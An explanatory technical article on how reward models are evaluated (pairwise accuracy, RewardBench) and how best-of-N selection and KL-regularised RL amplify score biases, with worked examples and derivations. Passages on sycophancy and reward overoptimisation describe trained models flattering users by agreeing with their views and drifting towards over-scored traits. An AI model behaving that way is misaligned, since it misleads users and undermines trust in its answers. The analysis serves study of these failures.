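# From pairwise reward accuracy to the outputs a selector picks

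## What does pairwise accuracy measure, and how are reward models used?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how good the response is. AI developers build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores in place of human judgement where asking a person each time would cost too much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT, relies on these scores, as do systems that generate several answers to a question and show the user only one.

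A *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. The *reference model* is the policy before any selection or further training. *True quality* is what a reward model's score should track. A checker can determine it for arithmetic, but for a poem or a piece of advice there are only people's comparisons, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a numerical true reward exists in such cases. Experimenters usually use a substitute, either a task with checkable answers or a stronger "gold" reward model whose scores they treat as the truth.

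### From comparisons to scores

Usually, an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, which leaves a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Some projects collect rankings instead. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Other labels come from language models acting as judges, or from automatic checks that pair a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one. A "chosen" response is only labelled better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

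To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the chance of response A winning against response B depends only on the difference d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference d is 1, and the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change d. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

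The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the data. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so labels the model considered unlikely change the weights more. The fitted score difference therefore reflects how strongly annotators agree. If nearly everyone picks A over B, the difference is large, even when A is better only by a corrected typo.

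### Pairwise accuracy

A reward model can be tested on new pairs of responses where the better one is known. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher, and pairwise error is one minus that share. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, count a pair as correct when the score difference and the difference in true quality have the same sign. Pairwise accuracy also depends on how the pairs are drawn. Sriraman and Block draw both responses independently from the reference model, so their pairwise error describes two "typical" responses. They count half an error when the responses tie in score or in true quality, but not both.

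Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward difference in each pair, so it leaves out much of the information in the rewards. The example below uses five responses to one prompt, A to E, with their true qualities, and three invented reward models.

| Response | True quality | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 4 | 4.9 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
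| D | 60 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| E | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4.7 |

Five responses make ten pairs. Model X misranks one pair (A and B), and Models Y and Z each misrank one (D and E), so all three have an accuracy of 90%. Yet a user who asks for the top-scoring response gets B from Model X and A from the other two. The mistake over D and E involves a larger quality gap, 50 points against 10, but it doesn't affect this user because both responses are at the bottom of the ranking. Model Z also scores the very poor E almost as high as the excellent A, but this doesn't lower its accuracy because E still ranks below A, B and C. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes ranking accuracy for treating every incorrect ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and a few even help.

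### What the benchmarks contain

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the first widely used public test of this kind in *RewardBench*. Each item is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores each response separately, and it wins if it gives the chosen one a higher score, so guessing gets 50%. The four main sections hold 2,985 items: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a definite reason for the label, such as working code and code with a bug, or a refusal and harmful text. Some of the easy chat pairs instead compare a response from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model.

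A problem with older test sets motivated that choice. Those sets recorded annotators' raw preferences, and accuracy on them topped out somewhere between 60% and 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. A reward model that scored 68% on such a set may have had little room to improve, whereas the leading open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 on RewardBench, with 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on hard chat. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs it was measured on.

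By 2025 the leading models had little room left to improve on the first RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares one chosen response with three rejected ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%, and most of its prompts are previously unpublished ones from real users. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following (for instance, "Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1, with domain scores ranging from 66.3 on precise instruction following to 98.4 on focus. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), 84.1 is still the highest RewardBench 2 result among the listed reward models that output a plain score.

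Some of the drop comes from the format alone, because the chosen response must beat all three rivals. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that reports both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy, calls best-of-N stricter because one ranking error fails the whole item. If a reward model wins 90% of the individual comparisons, its one-against-three accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% when the errors fall on the same prompts, 70% when no prompt has more than one error, and about 73% when errors are independent. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, also tests whether a model ranks all three or four candidates in the correct order.

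The ties domain is the only part of the two RewardBenches that uses the size of score differences as well as their order. Its items have several right answers (e.g. "Name a color of the rainbow"), and a reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Two ways of using a score

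The simpler use is *best-of-N*. The system draws N responses from the reference model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Lambert mentions that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N depends only on the rank order of the scores, so doubling every score, or rescaling them in any other way that preserves the order, doesn't change the output. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and then fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring ones.

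The other use changes the model. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of RLHF, the policy generates responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Here the size of score differences matters as well as their order, so training against Model Z would do little to make response E rarer relative to A. Left alone, the process would chase the score wherever it led, including into repetitive or nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the policy maximises

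average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new policy, divides each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If the new policy discards half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, every remaining response becomes twice as probable, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only one hundredth gives log 100, about 4.6 nats. The divergence grows quickly when the new policy gives high probability to responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce, and much more slowly when the new policy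 only stops producing some responses.

The coefficient β scales the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, narrowing the policy to that last hundredth incurs a penalty of 0.46 points, so it is worthwhile only if the average score rises by more. Lowering β reduces this penalty. Lowering β or raising N therefore increases the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly the system optimises for the score. One can also compute a KL divergence for best-of-N, although it involves no training, because picking winners produces a new distribution over responses, as training does.

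In either case, the reward model scores text that no benchmark contains. In RL, it scores *on-policy* responses, which are generated by the model being trained and change as training proceeds. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ substantially from those in training.

### Random error and systematic bias

Pairwise accuracy does not distinguish random label errors from systematic ones. Suppose two responses are equally good and one of them uses a bulleted list. If annotators pick at random, the list wins about half the time, and the fitted score difference shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. If annotators pick the list 55% of the time, collecting more labels does not remove the bias, and Bradley-Terry gives any response with a list a score advantage of 0.2.

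Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state that independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains after aggregation, even if the annotators never influence each other. They hypothesize that prolonged stress among annotators causes such a shift. No measurements support this hypothesis so far, but the statistical point holds whatever the cause.

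Random noise in training labels does fairly little harm to a reward model's benchmark scores. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise scored 80.4% on RewardBench, competitive with the noise-free version. The score fell to 53.2%, near chance, only when the labels were entirely random.

Biases towards a trait are easy to find. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set. When only one response was structured, for example as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to exaggerate one trait while holding the rest as steady as they could, and preference models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of cases. The two figures come from different pairs, and people liked the lists in the rewritten pairs too. The worst biases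 were towards vagueness and jargon, where the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time.

Agreement with the user is another such trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines this bias as annotators' tendency, other things equal, to reward answers that agree with the views in the prompt over true answers. One suggested source is an honest mistake, in which an annotator who shares the user's misconception marks the correction as the worse answer.

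A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again doesn't average out the errors. At that stage, errors are bias rather than noise if they follow a trait of the responses. Two reward models can both have 90% accuracy when one misjudges a scattered 10% of pairs and the other misjudges 10% by always scoring a flattering response above a better but blunt one.

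### Typical pairs and top scores

Pairwise accuracy is an average over pairs, and most pairs contain no outstanding response. Among 100 responses to a prompt there are 4,950 pairs, and any single response appears in only 99 of them, or 2%. A reward model could order 99 of the responses perfectly, rank the worst one first, and still have an accuracy of 98%. Best-of-100 would then return the worst response. Real reward models are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but Sriraman and Block find that best-of-N is vulnerable to a milder version of the problem at large N, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of differing quality. Selection and training both act on the *upper tail*, the small fraction of responses with the highest scores. A benchmark may contain few or no pairs from this tail, so it is unclear how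 well an error rate measured on typical pairs predicts the quality of the top-scoring responses.

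## How does picking the top score change the mix of outputs?

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both multiply the reference model's probability for each response by a weight that depends only on the response's score. We can use these weights to calculate how much more common any kind of response becomes.

### The best-of-N weight

We first assume that scores are continuous, so two different responses never tie. A response's *score quantile* U is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than it does. The median response has U = 0.5, and a response with U = 0.99 outscores 99% of the reference model's outputs.

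Suppose the first of the N draws has quantile U. It wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower. Each of them does so with probability U, and the draws are independent, so the chance of winning is U multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Any of the N draws could be the winner, which adds a factor of N:

weight = N × U^(N−1)

At N = 16, a response at the very top has a weight of 16, and the median response has a weight of about 0.0005. Responses above U = 0.83 become more common, and the rest become rarer. At N = 256, that threshold rises to U = 0.98, and the top 1% of the reference model's responses make up 92% of what users see.

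In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given response y when the number of possible responses is finite. Let F be the chance that one draw scores at most as high as y, and let F⁻ be the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores at most as high as y if all N draws do, which has probability F^N. Subtracting the chance that all N score strictly lower gives the probability of returning y, F^N − (F⁻)^N. With two equally likely answers, best-of-4 returns the worse one only when all four draws produce it, which happens one time in 16.

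Every output of best-of-N is one of the N draws, so selection can't return anything that the reference model never produces. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a language model normally gives every permitted sequence of words some positive probability, so in practice the limit depends on how rare a response is. U is at most 1, so the weight is at most N. If the reference model produces a response once in a million attempts, best-of-256 returns it at most once in about 3,900 attempts, even if it has the highest score of all.

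### How far best-of-N moves from the reference model

The KL divergence of best-of-N is the average logarithm of the weight, taken over the responses it returns. The logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log U. Among winners, log U averages −1/N (the integral of N × u^(N−1) × log u from 0 to 1), so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.19 nats at N = 2, 1.84 at N = 16, 4.55 at N = 256 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so even a thousand samples per prompt don't take the system very far from the reference model by this measure.

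Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is exact for continuous scores but can be far too high when the reference model has few possible responses. With two equally likely answers, the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is reached when the selector always returns the better one. The formula gives 4.55 nats at N = 256 and keeps growing with N. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is at most 0.13 nats too high at N = 256. So it should be accurate for long free-form answers and poor for a question that the model nearly always answers with "yes" or "no". *Information Theoretic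 Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound beyond finite lists of outputs.

The same paper bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the selected policy, by N − 1 − log N. At N = 256, the bound is about 249 nats. The two directions differ so much because best-of-N makes low-scoring responses extremely rare, which adds a lot to the divergence in this direction but very little in the usual one.

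### The RL weight

Suppose that RL training could set the probability of each response freely to maximise the average score minus β × KL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device that here keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Write π(y) for the new probability of response y, π₀(y) for the reference probability and s(y) for the score. At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference to the total, so

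s(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + s(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(s/β) under the reference model and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight is exp(s/β)/Z.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a shorter proof without calculus. For any policy q, substituting the formula into the objective and rearranging gives β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ π). The first term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = π, so the objective is highest only at q = π. According to the paper, physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

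In this formula, a score advantage of d multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(d/β). One extra point multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so β, unlike N, means little without the spread of the scores.

A small score advantage can also greatly increase a response's odds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if annotators choose one response 53% of the time instead of 50%, a perfectly fitted reward model gives it a score advantage of about 0.12. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by 3.3. Responses with equal scores keep their original odds against each other, so if the reference model writes one of two equally scored correct solutions a hundred times as often as the other, the ideal policy does too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed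 to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) traces the loss of variety in trained models to the objective itself, whatever algorithm is used. In common settings, such as a small β or equal scores for all correct answers, the ideal policy is already concentrated on a narrow set of responses.

The RL weight has no upper limit, whereas the best-of-N weight cannot exceed N. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response becomes as common as all the others together if it scores 1.4 points more than they do. Real training may never reach that point, because a response's score has no effect until the policy produces the response. For this reason, Wahi distinguishes between what a class of policies can represent and what a particular training run discovers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, likewise treats the exponential formula as an ideal that standard algorithms approximate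 when they run close to convergence with a flexible enough model, whereas the best-of-N formula describes the sampling exactly.

Soft best-of-N is a hybrid that connects the two. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(s/β). It approaches ordinary best-of-N as β shrinks and the RL optimum as N grows. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds its KL divergence from the reference model for scores between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, the bound is log(N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−1/β))). At N = 256 it is 5.5 nats for β = 0.1 and 2.0 nats for β = 0.5, so a system can draw many responses and still stay fairly close to the reference model.

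### When a trait becomes more common

Let g be 1 for responses with some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 for the rest. The average of g is then the share of responses with the trait. After reweighting, the share is the reference model's average of g × weight. The weights themselves average 1, because the new probabilities must sum to 1. So the change in the share is the average of g × weight minus the average of g times the average weight, which is the definition of a covariance:

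change in share = Cov(g, weight)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A trait therefore spreads if and only if it is over-represented among responses with high weights. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves this for both methods. Theorem 1 covers RL and Theorem 3 covers best-of-N:

RL: change = Cov(g, exp(s/β)) / Z

best-of-N: change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Both covariances are taken over the reference model's responses, so in principle one can predict the effect of selection or training before doing either. If g is a quantity such as length in words, the identities still hold and give the change in its average.

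Let p be the original share of responses with a yes-or-no trait, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(s/β) among responses with and without it. RL multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀ and changes its share by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. If the reference model almost never or almost always shows the trait, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the share can't change much unless m₁ and m₀ are very far apart. The paper applies this to sycophancy, explaining that when a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes, there are few agreeing responses for the optimisation to favour.

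Theorem 2 deals with weak optimisation pressure, meaning a large β. The exponential is then nearly a straight line, and the change in share is approximately

p(1 − p) × reward gap / β

where the reward gap is the difference in average score between responses with and without the trait. The direction now depends only on which group has the higher average. This is convenient because averages are easy to estimate from a modest sample, but it stops being reliable as the pressure rises.

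The paper gives an example in which the direction of the change flips. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose half of the responses have the trait and all of these score 1. Of the rest, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3. Responses with the trait therefore average 1, and the rest average 0.03. At β = 1, RL raises the trait's share from 50% to 70%. At β = 0.25, the share instead falls from 50% to 3%, because exp(3/β) is so large that the rare high scorers outweigh everything else. Best-of-N behaves similarly. Best-of-16 returns a response with the trait 92% of the time, because 16 draws seldom include a 3, but best-of-256 does so only 28% of the time.

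### A worked example with two equally good groups

Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, A and B, that are equally good on average and that the reference model produces equally often. A might be the answers with a bulleted list and B the answers in plain paragraphs. The reward model is slightly biased towards A. Scores in B are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores in A follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.1.

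A random A score minus a random B score is normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation √2. A therefore has a 52.8% chance of outscoring B, compared with 50% under an unbiased scorer.

For best-of-2, this figure is enough to calculate A's share of the selected outputs, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Both draws come from A a quarter of the time. Half of the time, one draw comes from each group, and the output from A is selected in 52.8% of these pairs. A's share is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.528 = 51.4%.

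With more draws, A's share of the selected outputs depends on the shape of the score distributions. At any score s, the ratio of A responses to B responses is the ratio of the two normal curves, exp(0.1s − 0.005), which is close to 1 in the middle of the distribution and rises slowly towards the top. The winner of best-of-256 scores about 2.9 on average. At that score there are 1.33 A responses for every B response, so A's selected share is 57%.

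The shift that keeps the 52.8% depends on the shape of the score distributions. For exponential distributions, in which the density falls by the same proportion with every extra point, it is 0.058 standard deviations. For uniform distributions, in which every score between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, it is 2.9% of the distribution's width. The table gives A's share of the output in each case. Its last row is for the ideal RL policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-256.

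| Method | KL (nats) | Normal scores | Exponential scores | Uniform scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 54.4% | 51.5% | 60.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 55.8% | 51.5% | 80.1% |
| Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 57.0% | 51.5% | 98.7% |
| RL | 4.55 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 98.2% |

With exponential scores, the ratio of A to B is about 1.06 to 1 at every score above the shift, so looking further up the tail doesn't change the mix. With uniform scores, A's range extends slightly beyond B's, and only A responses can score in the extra range. It holds only 1.4% of all responses, but 256 draws almost always include at least one of them, so the selector almost always picks A. The normal case lies between these two. A's share would eventually approach 100%, but extremely slowly. It is about 62% at a million draws,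 and reaching 90% would take more than 10^100 draws.

If the tail is heavier than exponential, with a density that falls off only as a power of the score, a small shift makes less difference further out. A's share then rises at first and drifts back towards 50% as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a general version of this ordering for scores that are the sum of a reward and an independent error. As N grows, the average reward of the selected response falls back towards the reference model's average if the errors have a heavy tail, levels off if the tail is exponential, and keeps rising if it is Gaussian, though each further gain takes more samples. The result applies to the two groups if we define the reward as 0.1 for responses in A and 0 for those in B.

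Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze best-of-N by comparing the highest scores in two groups, correct and incorrect answers. They show that going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time, whereas the outcome at large N depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. A classical theorem simplifies the large-N analysis. For most continuous distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three patterns after rescaling: one for thin tails such as the normal and exponential, one for heavy tails, and one for scores with an upper limit.

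To see how real scores are distributed, Yano and colleagues ran six leading reward models on 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They fitted the three kinds of distribution to the scores from one combination, maths problems answered by Pythia-12B, and judged the fit reasonably good. This supports the general approach, but a developer can't tell from it which column of the table applies to another reward model or type of prompt.

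### The same groups under reinforcement learning

RL multiplies the odds of A by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the two groups' average exponential weights. Every A score is a B score plus 0.1, which multiplies each weight in A's average by exp(0.1/β), so m₁/m₀ equals exp(0.1/β). At β = 1, A's share is 52.5%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e, or 2.72, and A's share is 73%. The straight-line approximation from Theorem 2 gives 75%, which is still quite close.

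However, the 73% relies on scores following a normal curve far above the average. With normal scores of standard deviation 1, β = 0.1 raises the average score by 10 standard deviations, for a KL divergence of about 50 nats. Best-of-N would need roughly 10^22 draws per prompt to get that far. No one knows whether the scores of a real language model's responses still follow a normal curve that far out, and it would be surprising if they did.

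Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence is fairer. Best-of-256 has a divergence of 4.55 nats, which RL matches at β = 0.33. RL then multiplies the odds of A by 1.35, giving A a share of 57.5%, compared with 57.0% for best-of-256. RL also achieves a somewhat higher average score (3.07 against 2.88), because the exponential formula gives the highest average score possible at a given divergence. Matching the divergence requires a β of 1.15 standard deviations for exponential scores and 0.025 for uniform scores, and the shares again agree to within half a percentage point. In this example, then, the mix of outputs depends much more on the size of the divergence than on whether selection or training produces it.

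The β that corresponds to a given N therefore depends heavily on the score distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses the same theory of maxima to relate β and N through the distribution of rewards, and finds that the large-sample approximation closely fits simulated normal scores for about 32 draws or more.

If scores are exponentially distributed, the average of exp(s/β) is finite only when β is larger than one standard deviation, and Dymetman's proof requires a finite average. As β falls towards that limit in RL, the odds of A rise towards 1.06 to 1, the same ceiling as for best-of-N. A real language model has a finite number of responses up to any given length, so the average is always finite in practice. But when β is small, a few extreme responses can make up most of the average, and a sample of ordinary responses is then a poor guide to which responses training will make more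 likely.

The pairwise bias was 52.8% in every case. Under best-of-256, one group's share of the selected outputs was 51.5%, 57% or 99%, depending on the shape of the tail. With normal scores, stronger optimisation pressure raised that share from 51.4% to 73%. The pairwise error rate therefore doesn't determine the mix of outputs by itself, because the mix also depends on the top of each group's score distribution and how strongly the system optimises.

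### Repeated rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that providers often update deployed models on fresh preference data. Suppose a developer runs RL several times with the same reward model and β, using the latest policy as the new reference model each round. Each round multiplies every probability by exp(s/β), up to a constant. After k rounds the total factor is exp(ks/β), the same as training once with β/k. In the two-group example, k rounds multiply the odds of A by exp(0.1k/β).

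If the KL penalty always refers to the original model instead, extra rounds don't change the ideal policy, because the objective stays the same. In a third possibility, repeated best-of-N, the developer trains the model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs and then selects from the new model. The winner's quantile is below u with probability u^N after one round and u^(N×N) after two, so two rounds of best-of-16 equal one round of best-of-256. The table shows A's share over the rounds, assuming that scores are normal and that training reproduces the ideal distribution each time.

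| Rounds | RL at β = 0.33, latest policy as reference | RL at β = 0.33, original model as reference | Repeated best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 57.5% | 67.1% |

In the first and last columns, each round moves the policy about 4.5 nats from its predecessor, but after five rounds the total distance from the original model is about 114 nats for RL and 27 for repeated best-of-N. A developer who checks the divergence only against the previous version would miss this and would see each round add the same modest skew.

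Without a KL penalty, nothing stops the process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses plain reward maximisation for a policy that chooses among a set of final outcomes. The log-odds between two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference in their update signals. An outcome's signal is its probability times its advantage (how much its reward exceeds the average). A slightly more probable outcome therefore gets a larger signal, which makes it more probable still. This happens even between equally rewarded outcomes, so random differences at the start are enough to determine which one takes over.

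Roe and colleagues gave real models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, and then ran several cycles of training, each on text from the previous model. When they fine-tuned on the outputs without preferring some over others, the trait usually stayed level or faded. It clearly grew in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. This is roughly what the covariance identity predicts, since without selection every response has the same weight, and a constant weight has zero covariance with any trait.

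The result was different with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and relies on the same exponential formula. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. This bias was much stronger than 52.8%, because the newer model's response won every pair. When training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference for the penalty, the optimistic and mystical traits grew from cycle to cycle, and in some runs they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset per cycle, and even there the growth ended after the second cycle.

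## How much real quality does selection gain when scores are noisy?

The two groups in the last example were equally good, so selection changed the mix of outputs but not their quality. Developers usually select to raise quality, and the size of the gain depends on how closely the scores track quality. In the simplest case, the pairwise accuracy alone is enough to calculate the gain.

### Scores with normal noise

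Suppose the true quality Q of the reference model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed, and each response's score is its quality plus noise, S = Q + Z. The noise Z is an error that varies from one response to the next, independently of quality, and is normally distributed with mean zero.

Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. Its square is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

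ρ² = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

To find the pairwise accuracy, take two random responses and let x be their difference in quality, divided by its standard deviation. The difference in score, scaled in the same way, is ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × y, where y comes from the errors and is a standard normal variable independent of x. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if x and this sum have the same sign. Now plot each pair as a point (x, y). The points scatter equally in all directions around the origin, so we only need to compare angles. The line where x is zero and the line where the score difference is zero cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The signs disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which cover a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle. Therefore

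pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* makes the same assumptions but expresses the accuracy as an integral and evaluates it numerically. The arcsine formula is the closed form of that integral.

The gain from best-of-N takes one more step. If we measure scores and qualities from their averages, responses with score s have an average quality of ρ²s. The winner's score is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.83 for N = 256). One standard deviation of the score equals 1/ρ standard deviations of quality, so

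expected gain in true quality = ρ² × m/ρ = ρ × m

in standard deviations of quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 2.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.83 |

A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly still delivers 71% of the possible gain, and going from 85% to 95% accuracy adds only about a tenth of that gain. But making up for a poor reward model takes many more draws. At 75% accuracy, it takes about 100 draws to match a perfect scorer that picks from 16, and nearly 20,000 to match one that picks from 256.

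The table assumes that accuracy is measured on random pairs of the reference model's own responses. Benchmark pairs are often further apart in quality, which raises measured accuracy. With the noise that gives 75% on random pairs, a reward model gets 92% of pairs right when the responses differ by two standard deviations of quality, but only 64% when they differ by half a standard deviation. A reward model that scores 92% on easy pairs could therefore belong in the second row of the table. Label errors lower measured accuracy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of 85% agrees with only 67.5% of them.

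### Regression to the mean

In best-of-16 selection at 75% accuracy, where quality and noise have the same standard deviation, the winner's score is on average 2.5 of those standard deviations above the mean. Of this, 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error in the response's favour. Similarly, the student with the top mark in an exam was probably both good and lucky, and will on average do less well in the next exam. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

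The fraction of the score gain that reflects real quality is ρ², regardless of the number of draws. This is 21% at a pairwise accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75%, 79% at 85% and 98% at 95%. A developer who looks only at the average score of the selected responses will therefore overestimate the improvement, by a factor of nearly five at 65% accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this effect *regressional Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, and the regressional kind is one of four in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Gao and colleagues prove that the factor ρ² is exact when quality and noise are both normal. It also holds approximately for noise of any other shape if quality is normal and the noise stays within narrow bounds.

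The same shortfall occurs in reinforcement learning. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) splits the score into true quality and a spurious part, and derives how the ideal RL policy reweights responses of each quality. The weight contains an extra factor, the average of exp(spurious part/β) among responses of that quality. If the spurious part is independent of quality, this factor is the same at every quality level and cancels, so at a given β the ideal policy produces exactly the same distribution of quality as it would with a noiseless score.

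Noise increases the KL divergence needed for a given gain in quality, because the policy also moves towards responses whose scores are too high by chance. With normally distributed scores, RL raises the average score by √(2 × KL) standard deviations and the average quality by ρ × √(2 × KL). At 75% accuracy, the same improvement in quality therefore takes twice the KL divergence as without noise.

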